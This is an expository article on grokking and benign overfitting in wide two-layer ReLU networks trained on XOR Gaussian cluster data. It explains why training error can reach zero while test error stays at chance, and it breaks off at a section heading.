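# Delayed generalisation in wide two-layer networks: why test error can stay at chance while training error falls

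## What does it mean to fit the training data and still guess on new data?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, and a training algorithm builds such a rule from labelled examples. The training error is the share of those examples that the rule mislabels. The test error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. Random guessing between two equally common classes gives a test error of 50%, the chance level. Training usually lowers both errors together, but sometimes the training error drops to zero while the test error stays at chance and falls only later in training, or never. The late fall is called delayed generalisation, or "grokking", the word that researchers at OpenAI chose in 2022 when they saw it on small arithmetic tasks.

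A rule can fit its training examples and still fail on new data, because the examples contain accidents as well as regularities. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* with a simplified model of images that consist of two patches. One patch holds a pattern that depends on the label, and the other holds random noise. A classifier that uses the pattern labels old and new images correctly. But if each noise patch contains more numbers than there are training images, another classifier can recover every training label from the noise alone, and it then labels new images at random. Both classifiers have zero training error. The same ambiguity arises in any overparameterised model, meaning one with more adjustable weights than training points, because many settings of the weights then fit the data exactly. Which setting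 training reaches, and when, depends on the network, the data and the training rule.

### The network and its training

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, work with a network that has one hidden layer of m neurons. Theorists call it a two-layer network, because it has two sets of weights. An input x is a list of p numbers, and the network turns it into a single number:

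f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, ⟨wⱼ, x⟩), with j running from 1 to m.

Each hidden neuron has a weight vector wⱼ, which is also a list of p numbers. The inner product ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large and positive when x points the same way as wⱼ. The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The network multiplies each neuron's value by an output weight aⱼ and adds up the results to get its output. The predicted label is the sign of the output, +1 or −1.

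Training starts with each entry of every wⱼ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ω. Each aⱼ is +1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability and stays fixed, so training changes only the mp hidden weights. How far these weights move depends partly on ω. In the lazy regime they hardly move, while in feature learning they move far enough to pick out directions that matter for the task.

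The quantity that training lowers is the logistic loss, the average over the n training points (xᵢ, yᵢ) of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ))). The product yᵢ f(xᵢ) is positive when the predicted sign is right. A point with an output near zero contributes log 2, about 0.69, and its contribution shrinks towards zero as the output grows in the right direction. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short way, set by the step size η, in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. For neuron j one step is

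wⱼ ← wⱼ + (η aⱼ / n) Σᵢ gᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, where the sum runs over the training points with ⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩ > 0.

The factor gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢ f(xᵢ))) is close to ½ while outputs are small and close to 0 once a point has a large correct output. Training changes a neuron's weights only by adding or subtracting training points, including both the informative part of each point and its noise. Xu and colleagues' experiments use p = 40,000, m = 1,000 and n = 200, so there are 40 million adjustable weights for 200 examples.

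### Two clusters and four clusters

The data in this line of theory come from a Gaussian mixture, meaning several clouds of points, each normally distributed around its own centre. In the simplest case there are two clouds. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and x equals yμ plus independent noise with standard deviation 1 in each of the p coordinates. In two dimensions, with μ pointing right, the plus cloud is on the right at μ, the minus cloud is on the left at −μ, and a vertical line down the middle separates them.

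The XOR mixture has four clouds, centred at ±μ₁ for label +1 and ±μ₂ for label −1, where μ₁ and μ₂ have the same length and are perpendicular. On the sheet, the plus clouds lie to the east and west, and the minus clouds to the north and south. The middle of the sheet is halfway between the two plus clouds and also halfway between the two minus clouds, so a straight line that separated the classes would need the middle on both of its sides, which is impossible. A line can classify at most three of the four clouds correctly. A line through the middle has a test error of 50%, because it always gives x and −x opposite labels, while in XOR data these points are equally likely and belong to the same class. The name comes from the logical operation "exclusive or", since if the sheet is turned by 45 degrees, the label depends only on whether the two coordinates of a centre have the same sign.

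A two-layer network can represent the right rule with four neurons. Two neurons with positive output weights point along μ₁ and −μ₁, and two with negative output weights point along μ₂ and −μ₂. Their sum is proportional to |⟨μ₁, x⟩| − |⟨μ₂, x⟩|, which is positive near the east and west clouds and negative near the others. Training can find something close to this. In *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021) trained a network with only four hidden neurons on an XOR-like mixture, using a new example at every step. Its error came close to that of an "oracle" that knows the centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. So when a much wider network stays at chance on XOR data, the cause is not a lack of expressive power.

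### Signal, noise and wrong labels

How hard the clusters are to learn depends on two comparisons. The first is between the length of a centre, ‖μ‖, and the scatter in any single direction, which is 1. It determines the lowest error that a rule with perfect knowledge of the distribution could reach. For the XOR mixture, Refinetti and colleagues give this oracle error as ½(1 − erf(‖μ‖/2)²), where erf is the error function. This error is about 36% for centres of length 1 and about 0.04% for centres of length 5. A learner that has to find the centres from data faces a less favourable comparison, between ‖μ‖ and the total length of the noise, which is about √p because the noise has p coordinates. Cao and colleagues therefore define the signal-to-noise ratio as the length of the signal divided by the length of the noise, which is ‖μ‖/√p with unit scatter.

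The two comparisons give very different results in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. Their centres have a length of about 35, so neighbouring clouds lie some 50 standard deviations apart and the oracle error is practically zero. But the noise in each point has a length of about 200, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.18. The centre accounts for only some 3% of a point's squared length, so a single example gives very little information about where the centres are.

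Theorists often flip each training label with probability q. With q at 5%, as in those experiments, about ten of the 200 training labels are wrong. When the clouds hardly overlap, a rule based on the centres disagrees with the flipped labels and so has a training error of about q. A network with zero training error must therefore have fitted those ten points by using their noise. The lowest possible test error depends on whether the test labels are flipped too. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, draw test labels with the same flips, so no classifier can have an error below q. Xu and colleagues score new points against the true labels, so the lowest possible error is near zero.

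Overfitting, in this literature, means fitting all the training labels, including wrong ones. It is benign if the test error is still close to the best achievable and harmful if the test error is clearly worse, which in the theorem of Kou and colleagues means at least q + 0.1. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) divides the harmful cases by the limit of the test error as n grows. Overfitting is catastrophic if the limit is chance level and tempered if it lies between chance and the optimum. In the paper's experiments, a deep image classifier trained to fit partly wrong labels on photographs of animals and vehicles showed tempered overfitting. These terms describe a network at one moment of training. Xu and colleagues proved that a single run on the XOR mixture can pass from catastrophic to benign overfitting while still fitting every training label.

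### Fitting time and generalisation time

The fitting time is the first step at which the training error is at most a stated level δ₁, and the generalisation time is the first step at which the test error is at most a stated level δ₂. Either time is infinite if the error never reaches its level. Generalisation is delayed when the generalisation time is finite and much later than the fitting time. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, define such times for accuracy, which is one minus the error.

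"Much later" has no agreed meaning. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, requires a grokking time "substantially larger" than the memorisation time but doesn't specify a factor. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, avoid the question by proving lower bounds on the gap. They measure it from the last step at which the training loss is above one level to the first step at which the test loss is below another. Using the last step guards against a training loss that dips below its level and rises again. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) handles the same problem by requiring 98% test accuracy at three consecutive evaluations, since accuracy can swing rapidly across the threshold at large step sizes.

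Giving the exact training steps also makes clear how much a theorem proves. For the XOR mixture, Xu and colleagues prove that the network fits the training data perfectly at step 1 but has near-random test error, and that its test error is near zero from step Cn^0.01, for some constant C, to step √n. The theorem does not cover the steps in between, so, as Xu, Vardi and Safran point out, generalisation could in principle begin at step 2. The theorem proves that generalisation comes after fitting, but not that the delay is long.

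### Four patterns of error curves

In the ordinary case the two errors fall together. Four other patterns occur, and three of them are easy to mistake for delayed generalisation.

In delayed generalisation, the training error falls early and the test error falls later. Both falls happen in finite time, and the gap between them is long compared with the time the network takes to fit the training data.

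In permanent memorisation the training error falls but the test error never does, so the generalisation time is infinite. Gning and Dohmatob derive an example from a relative of the two-cluster data, in which one coordinate reveals the label exactly and all the others are noise. In their model the test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖w‖), where θ is the contribution of the informative coordinate to the output, w is the vector of weights on the noise coordinates, and Φ is the normal distribution function. When there are more noise coordinates than training points, the noise weights can fit the labels on their own, θ tends to zero, and the test accuracy tends to Φ(0), which is 50%. While a run is in progress, nobody can distinguish this pattern from delayed generalisation by the test error, which stays at chance in both cases. The training curve is not enough to distinguish them either, because Amir shows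 that, in general, training dynamics alone do not determine whether or when generalisation occurs.

A shared plateau is a stretch of training in which both training and test error stay at chance. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, analyse a close variant of the XOR mixture. The inputs come from a single Gaussian cloud and are labelled by quadrant, so many lie right next to the boundary. Early in training, the network's outputs stay small and the loss barely moves, while the neurons slowly turn towards the four useful directions. Each step uses new examples, so there is no fixed training set to memorise and no gap can open between training and test error. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the same steady internal change behind abrupt training curves for parity tasks, where the label is the product of a few ±1 inputs.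 In this kind of plateau, the fitting time and the generalisation time are both late, and the delay between them is close to zero.

In late overfitting, both errors fall first and the test error rises later. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, find this in wide networks that learn to predict a noisy number rather than a class. The network learns the real pattern early, with almost no gap between training and test error. Much later, after a time that grows in proportion to m, it fits the noise and the test error rises. If we recorded only the first step at which the test error was low, we would count such a run as a success.

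### What makes a delay look long or short

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) dates the onset of grokking to the first step with a test accuracy above 99%. Runs took 3,398 steps on average to reach that point with one setting of weight decay, a small pull of all weights towards zero at each step, and 1,528 with twice as much decay. The paper classes the slower runs as grokking and the faster ones as early generalisation, using a cut-off placed in the gap between the two groups after the results were in. This is a reasonable convention, but another study could class the faster runs as grokking too. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) instead fits an S-shaped curve to each accuracy record and compares the halfway points.

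Accuracy can jump even when the loss changes smoothly. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a purely linear model to predict numbers and counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a small cut-off. Training and test loss both decay smoothly, the test loss more slowly, and each accuracy curve rises sharply when its loss passes the cut-off. The model does not change suddenly at that point, and they call the apparent leap from memorising to understanding an artefact of the accuracy measure. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) plots a single run with several cut-offs. The run seems to grok with some and not with others, while the training loss tracks the test loss throughout. The paper concludes that loss is the right quantity to study.

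That objection has less force for the cluster data. The labels are +1 and −1, so a prediction's sign is either right or wrong with no cut-off to tune, and a fall in test error from 50% to nearly zero is a real change in what the network can do. But the choice of measure matters there too, in the opposite direction. Xu and colleagues use a step size η of 10⁻¹² in their main experiment. By their approximation, the output on a training point after the first step is about ηp/(8n), or 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Every sign is right, yet the training loss differs from its starting value of log 2 only in the eleventh decimal place. Their theorem also requires a step size so small that the loss stays near log 2 for the whole period it covers. The result is about errors, and the training and test loss curves from the same run would both look flat. Under a definition like Amir's, which dates memorisation by a low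 training loss, this network has not memorised anything yet.

The time axis also affects how long the delay looks. Plots of grokking commonly use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios of time. A network that fits at step 1 and generalises at step 15 therefore shows the same gap as one that fits at step 1,000 and generalises at step 15,000. On a linear axis running to 15,000 steps, the first gap would be invisible. A logarithmic axis can also make a long delay late in training look short. In the plots of *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, a narrow gap between the curves at the right-hand edge represents several thousand passes through the data.

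## Why can a network fit every training point without learning what separates the classes?

The network in Xu and colleagues' experiments has 40 million weights for 200 examples, but far fewer are enough to memorise those examples. A linear rule with one weight per input coordinate, 40,000 in all, can fit every training label in the XOR mixture, including the flipped ones, yet it does no better than chance on new points. This happens because of the geometry of random points when the number of dimensions p is large.

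### Random points are nearly at right angles

Two independent noise vectors ξ and ξ′, each with p standard normal coordinates, are nearly perpendicular when p is large. Each has a squared length close to p. Their inner product ⟨ξ, ξ′⟩ is a sum of p terms that are negative as often as positive, so the terms largely cancel and the sum is typically about √p in size. The cosine of the angle between the vectors is the inner product divided by both lengths, so it is typically about 1/√p in size. The angle is usually within six degrees of a right angle in 100 dimensions and within a third of a degree in 40,000.

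The cluster centres change the angles between points only a little, so even points from the same cluster are almost perpendicular. In the experiments ‖μ‖ is 2.5√(p/n), so ‖μ‖² is 1,250. Two points from the same cluster have an inner product of about 1,250, while each has a squared length of about p + ‖μ‖² = 41,250. Their cosine is therefore 0.03, and the angle between them is about 88 degrees. For points from opposite clusters, the angle is about 92 degrees.

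Memorising is easy if the training points are exactly perpendicular to each other. Let Σ yᵢxᵢ be the sum of the points, each multiplied by its label yᵢ = ±1. The inner product of this vector with the training point xₖ is yₖ‖xₖ‖², because every other point contributes zero. Its sign is yₖ, so the vector classifies every training point correctly, whatever the labels are. This works because each label can be stored along its own point's direction without affecting the predictions for the others.

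In tight clusters, by contrast, points are almost parallel, so a rule that fits one point also fits its neighbours. *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-Layer Networks?* (Chatterji, Long and Bartlett, 2021) studies four such clusters, two per class, in which every point is close to its cluster's centre compared with the centre's distance from the origin. The paper proves that a single gradient step can bring a wide network's training loss close to zero. However, all points in a cluster share one label in this data. A flipped label would be hard to fit because the nearby points would be almost identical but have the opposite label, whereas in the high-dimensional mixture a flipped label is no harder to fit than a correct one.

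### The score of a training point

The averaging classifier labels x by the sign of ⟨Σ yᵢxᵢ, x⟩. It needs no optimisation, and a two-layer network on XOR data behaves approximately like it after one gradient step. To see what it does with real, slightly non-perpendicular points, write each training point as xᵢ = cᵢ + ξᵢ, where cᵢ is the centre of its cluster and ξᵢ its noise. Multiplying the score of the training point xₖ by its label yₖ gives a number that is positive exactly when the rule fits that label:

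yₖ⟨Σ yᵢxᵢ, xₖ⟩ = ‖xₖ‖² + yₖDₖ‖μ‖² + Rₖ.

The term ‖xₖ‖² comes from the point's inner product with itself. The label enters this term twice, as yₖ² = 1, so the term is positive whether the label is correct or flipped.

The cluster term yₖDₖ‖μ‖² comes from the cluster centres. Another point in the same cluster as xₖ contributes yᵢ‖μ‖², a point in the opposite cluster contributes −yᵢ‖μ‖², and points in the other class's clusters contribute nothing because their centres are perpendicular to cₖ. So Dₖ is the sum of the labels of the other points in xₖ's cluster minus the sum of the labels in the opposite cluster. In XOR data these two clusters have the same true label, so the two sums nearly cancel, leaving only a chance imbalance.

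The cross terms Rₖ contain everything involving the noise of two different points, or the noise of one point and the centre of another. Each has a random sign.

In the experiment, each point's own term is about 41,250 and varies by only a few hundred from point to point. A training point adds +1 or −1 to the imbalance with probability ¼ each and otherwise adds nothing. The imbalance therefore has a standard deviation of √(n/2) = 10, so the cluster term is typically about ±12,500. Flipping some labels at random does not change this. The noise-with-noise products add up to about √(np), or 2,800, and including the noise-with-centre products raises the cross terms only to about 2,900.

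Suppose, leaving flipped labels aside, that the sample has 55 points around μ₁ and 45 around −μ₁. A point in the smaller cluster has 44 other points in its own cluster and 55 in the opposite one, so the cluster term reduces its margin by 11 × 1,250 = 13,750. The remaining margin is 27,500, more than nine times the typical size of the cross terms. The cluster term alone would cancel the own term only if the imbalance reached 33 points, which is more than three times its standard deviation. The averaging classifier therefore nearly always fits all 200 labels, including the ten or so that are wrong.

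The outcome depends on the length of the centres. As ‖μ‖² grows, the cluster term typically grows ten times as fast as the own term. The two are equal at a centre length of about 67, roughly twice the length in the experiment, and beyond that the rule starts to miss training points. Xu and colleagues cite *Random Feature Amplification* (2022), an earlier analysis of the same XOR data with longer centres. In that analysis, a network whose training was stopped early classified new points perfectly while its training error stayed near q, so it learned the pattern without first memorising the exceptions.

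The theorem of Xu and colleagues applies to a more extreme setting than this experiment, with p at least Cn²‖μ‖² for a large constant C. For 200 points and centres of this length, that would mean more than 50 million dimensions. The own term then exceeds the cluster term even if the contributions of all the points in the sample add up in the same direction. At the experiment's 40,000 dimensions this is not guaranteed, because the cluster term could reach 200 × 1,250 = 250,000, about six times the own term. The network can still memorise the training points there because the contributions of opposite clusters cancel, but this also removes the signal it would need to classify new points.

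### The score of a new point

A new point x was not in the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ, so it has no own term. Its noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise of every training point, so the labels the rule stored in those directions contribute only cross terms of random sign. Any accuracy above chance on new points must therefore come from the cluster term.

In the sample with 55 points around μ₁ and 45 around −μ₁, the cluster term is 10 × 1,250 = +12,500 for a new point near μ₁ and −12,500 for one near −μ₁. Both points belong to the plus class. Because 12,500 is more than four times the size of the cross terms, the rule classifies nearly all new points near μ₁ correctly and nearly all those near −μ₁ incorrectly. In each class, the rule is accurate only on the cluster that happened to supply more training points. If the minus class has 47 points around μ₂ and 53 around −μ₂, the same calculation gives more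 than 99% accuracy on new points near −μ₂ and less than 1% on those near μ₂.

The average error over the four clusters is exactly 50% for any sample, as it is for any line through the middle of XOR data, because the error rates of two opposite clusters add up to 100%. The error within each cluster would be near 0% or 100%, so the average doesn't come from random guessing on individual points. Small chance variations in the sample would determine which clusters had the high error.

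Shorter centres also give 50% error, but the individual predictions are much closer to random guesses. With ‖μ‖ = 10 and an imbalance of 10 points, the cluster term would be only 1,000, well below the cross terms, and the rule would misclassify about 36% of the larger cluster and 64% of the smaller one. For a fixed p, which of the two cases occurs depends on the length of the centres and not on n, because the cluster term and the cross terms both grow in proportion to √n.

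Xu and colleagues' proof also relies on the imbalance. The network is only approximately linear, so the cluster term must outweigh the approximation error before they can pair x with −x. They show that, with high probability, the sizes of two opposite clusters differ by at least n^(½−ε), which is nearly √n because ε is a constant below 0.00025. This step would fail for a perfectly balanced sample.

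### Two clusters with opposite labels

The result changes if opposite clusters have opposite labels, with plus points around μ and minus points around −μ. Each correctly labelled point then adds +μ to the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ, whichever cluster it comes from, and each flipped one adds −μ. With ten flipped labels among 200, the centres add up to 180μ instead of nearly cancelling. The table gives the terms for p = 40,000 and n = 200. If the total is positive, the rule predicts a training point's given label or a new point's true label.

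| | XOR mixture, ‖μ‖² = 1,250 | Two clusters, ‖μ‖² = 1,250 | Two clusters, ‖μ‖² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own term, training points only | +41,250 | +41,250 | +40,100 |
| Cluster term, correct training label | about ±12,500 | +223,750 | +17,900 |
| Cluster term, flipped training label | about ±12,500 | −226,250 | −18,100 |
| Cluster term, new point | about ±12,500 | +225,000 | +18,000 |
| Typical size of cross terms | 2,900 | 7,000 | 3,400 |
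| Fits the flipped labels? | yes | no | yes |
| Test error | 50% | practically zero | practically zero |

The last column shows benign overfitting without any delay. The cluster term is more than five times the cross terms, which is large enough to classify new points, but it is still smaller than the own term, so the rule also fits the flipped labels. If a network reaches this rule in one step, its training and test error fall together.

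With the longer centres in the middle column, the model generalises before it fits every training point, the reverse of grokking. The averaging classifier immediately labels new points almost perfectly, but it misses the ten flipped training points because their own terms are too small to outweigh the signal. A linear model needs a different rule to fit them. On linearly separable data, gradient descent with the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, the shortest weight vector w for which yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ is at least 1 at every training point.

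A short calculation gives this vector if we treat the noise vectors as exactly perpendicular to each other and to μ. Let s be ⟨w, μ⟩, the contribution of the centre. A correctly labelled point gets s from its centre and needs 1 − s from its noise. A flipped point gets −s and needs 1 + s. The squared length of w is then

s²/‖μ‖² + [190(1 − s)² + 10(1 + s)²]/p,

which is smallest at s = 180/(200 + p/‖μ‖²), about 0.78. So the noise of each correct point supplies 0.22, and the noise of each flipped point supplies 1.78, eight times as much. The rule fits all 200 labels, and each cluster centre still lies s/‖w‖, about 20 standard deviations, from the boundary between the classes. Almost no new point falls on the wrong side.

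A distance of 20 is enough even though the noise in each point has a length of about 200. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) explain the geometry in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*. The points of a cluster lie close to a sphere of radius √p around its centre, and the boundary cuts through that sphere at distance 20 from the centre. In high dimension, almost the whole surface of a sphere lies within a few units of any flat cut through its centre, however large the radius. Very little of the surface therefore lies beyond the boundary, although a drawing would show nearly half of it there. This is the same fact as near-perpendicularity, that a random direction has almost no component along any given one. The distance of 20 should therefore be compared with the scatter in a single direction, which is 1.

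They also find that flipped labels limit how much longer centres help. Without flipped labels, the bound on test error falls steadily as ‖μ‖ grows, but with them it keeps a term of order qn/p that does not depend on ‖μ‖. As the calculation above shows, however long the centres are, the rule needs a fixed amount of weight in useless directions to push ten points across the boundary by means of their noise. In the worked example, this keeps the centres within about 29 standard deviations of the boundary. That distance is ample, so the limit matters only when p is not much larger than n.

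### What theorists proved for separable clusters

The two-cluster results came before the XOR result, and they show what was new about the delay. In *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, Chatterji and Long (2020) proved that, with enough dimensions, the maximum-margin rule's test error on two clusters approaches the share of corrupted training labels, even if an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, up to a limited share. Their result covers short centres, with ‖μ‖² well below p/n (200 in the worked example). Hashimoto and colleagues extend it to longer centres, including the range of ‖μ‖² that contains 1,250. However, their sharpest result for Gaussian noise requires p to exceed n² by a large constant factor, whereas p equals n² in the experiment.

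Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, extended the result to two-layer networks of any width. They use a smoothed leaky ReLU, an activation with a reduced but nonzero slope for negative inputs. Gradient descent drives the training loss arbitrarily low, even on the flipped labels, while the test error stays below q + 2exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)) for a constant C. The proof tracks the factors gᵢ, which determine how strongly each training point contributes to each weight update. Because the points are nearly perpendicular, the ratio of the largest gᵢ to the smallest stays below a constant throughout training. A small minority of flipped points therefore never dominates the updates, and each gradient step changes the output on a new point much as the averaging classifier would.

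The lemma behind their test-error bound holds from the first step, so the network generalises immediately and only the training loss takes longer to fall. Xu and colleagues remark that no earlier result for linearly separable data showed a delay between harmful overfitting and generalisation. The delay on XOR data comes from the cancellation between opposite clusters, and neither high dimension nor flipped labels produces it alone.

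Networks trained on photographs fit their training points in yet another order. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained fully connected networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, after changing 30% of the labels. Their deepest network fitted only the correctly labelled images during the first 100 passes through the data, and fitted the wrong labels later, up to about pass 7,000. Fitting right and wrong labels in the same step, as on the XOR mixture, depends on the training points being nearly perpendicular to one another. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 images cannot all be, because each has only 3,072 input values.

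### Memorising with fewer dimensions

The proofs assume more dimensions than memorising seems to need. Frei and colleagues require p to be at least a large constant times n² log n, which for 200 points is more than 200,000 even before the constant. The n² arises because the proof bounds each pair of points separately, so it must allow for all n − 1 inner products adding up in the same direction, for a total of about n√(p log n). With random signs, the total is only about √(np), and the averaging classifier then needs p to grow like n log n.

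When the dimension p is at least the number of training points n, Gaussian points are linearly independent, so some linear rule fits any assignment of labels exactly, even if the points are far from perpendicular. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) proves that two-layer leaky ReLU networks trained with the hinge loss (a loss that is zero once a point is on the right side by a set margin) can overfit benignly or harmfully when p is only proportional to n, depending on the signal-to-noise ratio. The proof relies on approximate margin maximisation instead of near-perpendicular data.

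Frei and colleagues left open whether benign overfitting can survive when there are more examples than dimensions. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) shows that it can for inputs spread evenly over a sphere whose dimension stays fixed as the number of examples grows. The trained network approaches a smooth fit plus narrow spikes, which memorise the training points by correcting the output in a small neighbourhood of each. New points rarely land on a spike, so the spikes do little harm. The result depends on a special initialisation in which some neurons respond only to tiny caps of the sphere, so it leaves open whether ordinary random starting weights would also lead to benign overfitting.

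None of these lower-dimensional results covers the XOR mixture. Xu and colleagues' proof relies throughout on the points being nearly perpendicular, and they leave open how test error behaves when p is not large compared with n. They cite earlier experiments in which overfitting became less benign as p shrank relative to n.

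## What does the first gradient step do?

One gradient step from very small starting weights turns a network of a thousand ReLU neurons into something close to a linear rule, even though four such neurons are enough to represent the XOR rule. Xu and colleagues show that this linear rule is the averaging classifier, which fits nearly perpendicular training points but does no better than chance on XOR test data. Their derivation depends on which training points each neuron is active on and the sign of its output weight, both of which are random at the start.

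### From the update formula to a linear rule

Before the first step, every output of the network is close to zero. In Xu and colleagues' experiments the starting weights have a standard deviation ω of 10⁻¹⁵, which makes the output on a typical point about 10⁻¹³. The factor gᵢ in the update formula is then ½ for practical purposes at every training point, so all points have equal weight. Neuron j moves from wⱼ to

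wⱼ + (η aⱼ / 2n) vⱼ, where vⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢⱼ yᵢ xᵢ.

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active on xᵢ at the start, meaning ⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩ > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The starting vector wⱼ is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so a neuron is active on any given point with probability ½. Because the points are nearly perpendicular, its activity on one point is almost independent of its activity on another. In the experiments, a neuron that is active on one point has about a 51% chance of being active on another point from the same cluster. So vⱼ is a signed sum over an almost random half of the training set, a different half for each neuron.

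Suppose now that the starting weights are negligible next to the update. Write z for ⟨vⱼ, x⟩, where x is any input. A neuron with output weight +1/√m has moved along +vⱼ, and it contributes (η/2nm) max(0, z) to the network's output. A neuron with output weight −1/√m has moved along −vⱼ, and it contributes −(η/2nm) max(0, −z). Both signs are equally likely, so the average contribution is

(η/2nm) × ½ × [max(0, z) − max(0, −z)] = (η/4nm) z,

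because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) equals z for every z. For z = 3 it is 3 − 0, and for z = −3 it is 0 − 3. Each neuron still has a bend at zero, but the average over the two signs is a straight line.

This step requires the sign of aⱼ to be independent of the half of the data that neuron j is active on, which holds because the two come from separate random draws. Adding up all m neurons gives (η/4n) times the inner product of x with the average of the vectors vⱼ. Each training point appears in about half of these vectors, so their average is ½ Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the result is

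f(x) ≈ (η/8n) ⟨Σ yᵢxᵢ, x⟩.

The 8 is the product of three factors of 2: one from gᵢ = ½, one from the ReLU and one from the random activity.

The formula becomes exact only as m grows without limit, but it is already close with a thousand neurons. In the earlier sample with 55 points around μ₁ and 45 around −μ₁, random differences between neurons typically change the output on a new point near μ₁ by about 6% of the formula's value, which is far too little to change its sign.

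### What happens inside the neurons

Counting neurons gives the same result for a training point and shows how the network stores its label. Take a point xₖ with label +1. About a quarter of all neurons have a positive output weight and are active on xₖ at the start. The step adds a multiple of xₖ to their weights, which raises their inner product with xₖ by about ηp/(2n√m). Another quarter are active on xₖ but have a negative output weight. The step subtracts xₖ from their weights, and their inner product with xₖ falls below zero, so they no longer respond to it. The remaining half were inactive on xₖ and add only smaller terms from other points. The output on xₖ is therefore about

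(m/4) × (1/√m) × ηp/(2n√m) = ηp/(8n),

which is what the linear formula gives for the point's own term. In the experiments, about 250 of the 1,000 neurons carry the label of any one training point, whether it is correct or flipped.

No neuron has stored the label of a new point. Neuron j's response to a new point near μ₁ depends mainly on a count Dⱼ, the number of training points around μ₁ on which the neuron was active minus the number around −μ₁, with flipped points counted negatively. The step gives the neuron an inner product of about (η aⱼ/2n) Dⱼ‖μ‖² with the centre μ₁. In the experiments, Dⱼ has a standard deviation of about 5 across neurons and is centred on half the imbalance in the sample. Some neurons therefore lean towards μ₁ by chance and others towards −μ₁, and the same happens with ±μ₂.

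After one step, the neurons have not divided by the sign of their output weights. Ideally, those with positive weights would align with ±μ₁ and those with negative weights with ±μ₂. Xu and colleagues plot how strongly the positive neurons align with each centre, and find nearly the same distribution for μ₁ and μ₂. In the network's output, the random alignments of individual neurons average out, leaving only the effect of the sample's imbalance, so the test error is 50%.

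### What the theorem guarantees, and under which conditions

The first part of Xu and colleagues' main theorem states that, with high probability, the network assigns every training point its given label at every step from 1 to √n. The second part states that the test error at step 1 lies between ½(1 − n^(−ε)) and ½(1 + n^(−ε)), where ε is a positive constant below 0.00025.

As n grows, both limits approach ½, but extremely slowly. For 200 training points, they allow any test error between about 0.1% and 99.9%. They confine the error to between 45% and 55% only if n is at least 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. Much of this looseness comes from a crude allowance for unusual new points. For all other new points, pairing x with −x gives an error of exactly ½. Even so, at realistic sizes the evidence for near-chance test error comes from the direct calculation and simulations, not from these limits.

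The theorem has six assumptions, five of which contain the same large constant C. The last column of the table shows whether the main experiment satisfies each assumption under the most lenient reading, C = 1.

| Assumption | Condition | Purpose | Main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: long centres | ‖μ‖² ≥ C n^0.51 √p | Makes the cluster signal larger than the chance products of noise | Not met: 1,250 against 2,980 |
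| A2: many dimensions | p ≥ C n²‖μ‖² | Makes the points nearly perpendicular, so that each one's own term dominates | Not met: 40,000 against 50 million |
| A3: few flipped labels | q ≤ 1/C | Stops wrong labels from steering the neurons | Met |
| A4: small step | η ≤ 1/(Cnp) | Keeps outputs near zero and every gᵢ near ½ for √n steps | Met |
| A5: tiny start | ω n m^(3/2) p ≤ η‖μ‖² | Makes the first update large compared with the starting weights | Not met: 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ against 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ |
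| A6: enough neurons | m ≥ C n^0.02 | Brings averages over neurons close to their expected values | Met |

The proof relies mainly on A2 for the training labels. For the test error, it must show that the cluster term determines the sign of the output. Errors from leftover starting weights, products of noise, and the limited number of neurons could prevent this, but A5, A1 and A6 respectively keep them small.

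A1 sets a minimum length for the centres and A2 a maximum, and both can hold only if p is at least C⁴n^5.02. For 200 training points, that is about 350 billion dimensions even with C = 1. Yet the experiment with 40,000 dimensions behaves as the theorem predicts, so the conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. The proof again assumes the worst case for the small errors, which mostly cancel in a real run.

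The experiment misses A5 by a factor of about 200,000, but the starting weights are still negligible in the sense that they hardly ever decide the sign of the prediction. In the sample with 55 and 45 points, the output on a new point near μ₁ after one step is about 7.8 × 10⁻¹², more than fifty times the typical output at the start.

### A step is large or small compared with the starting weights

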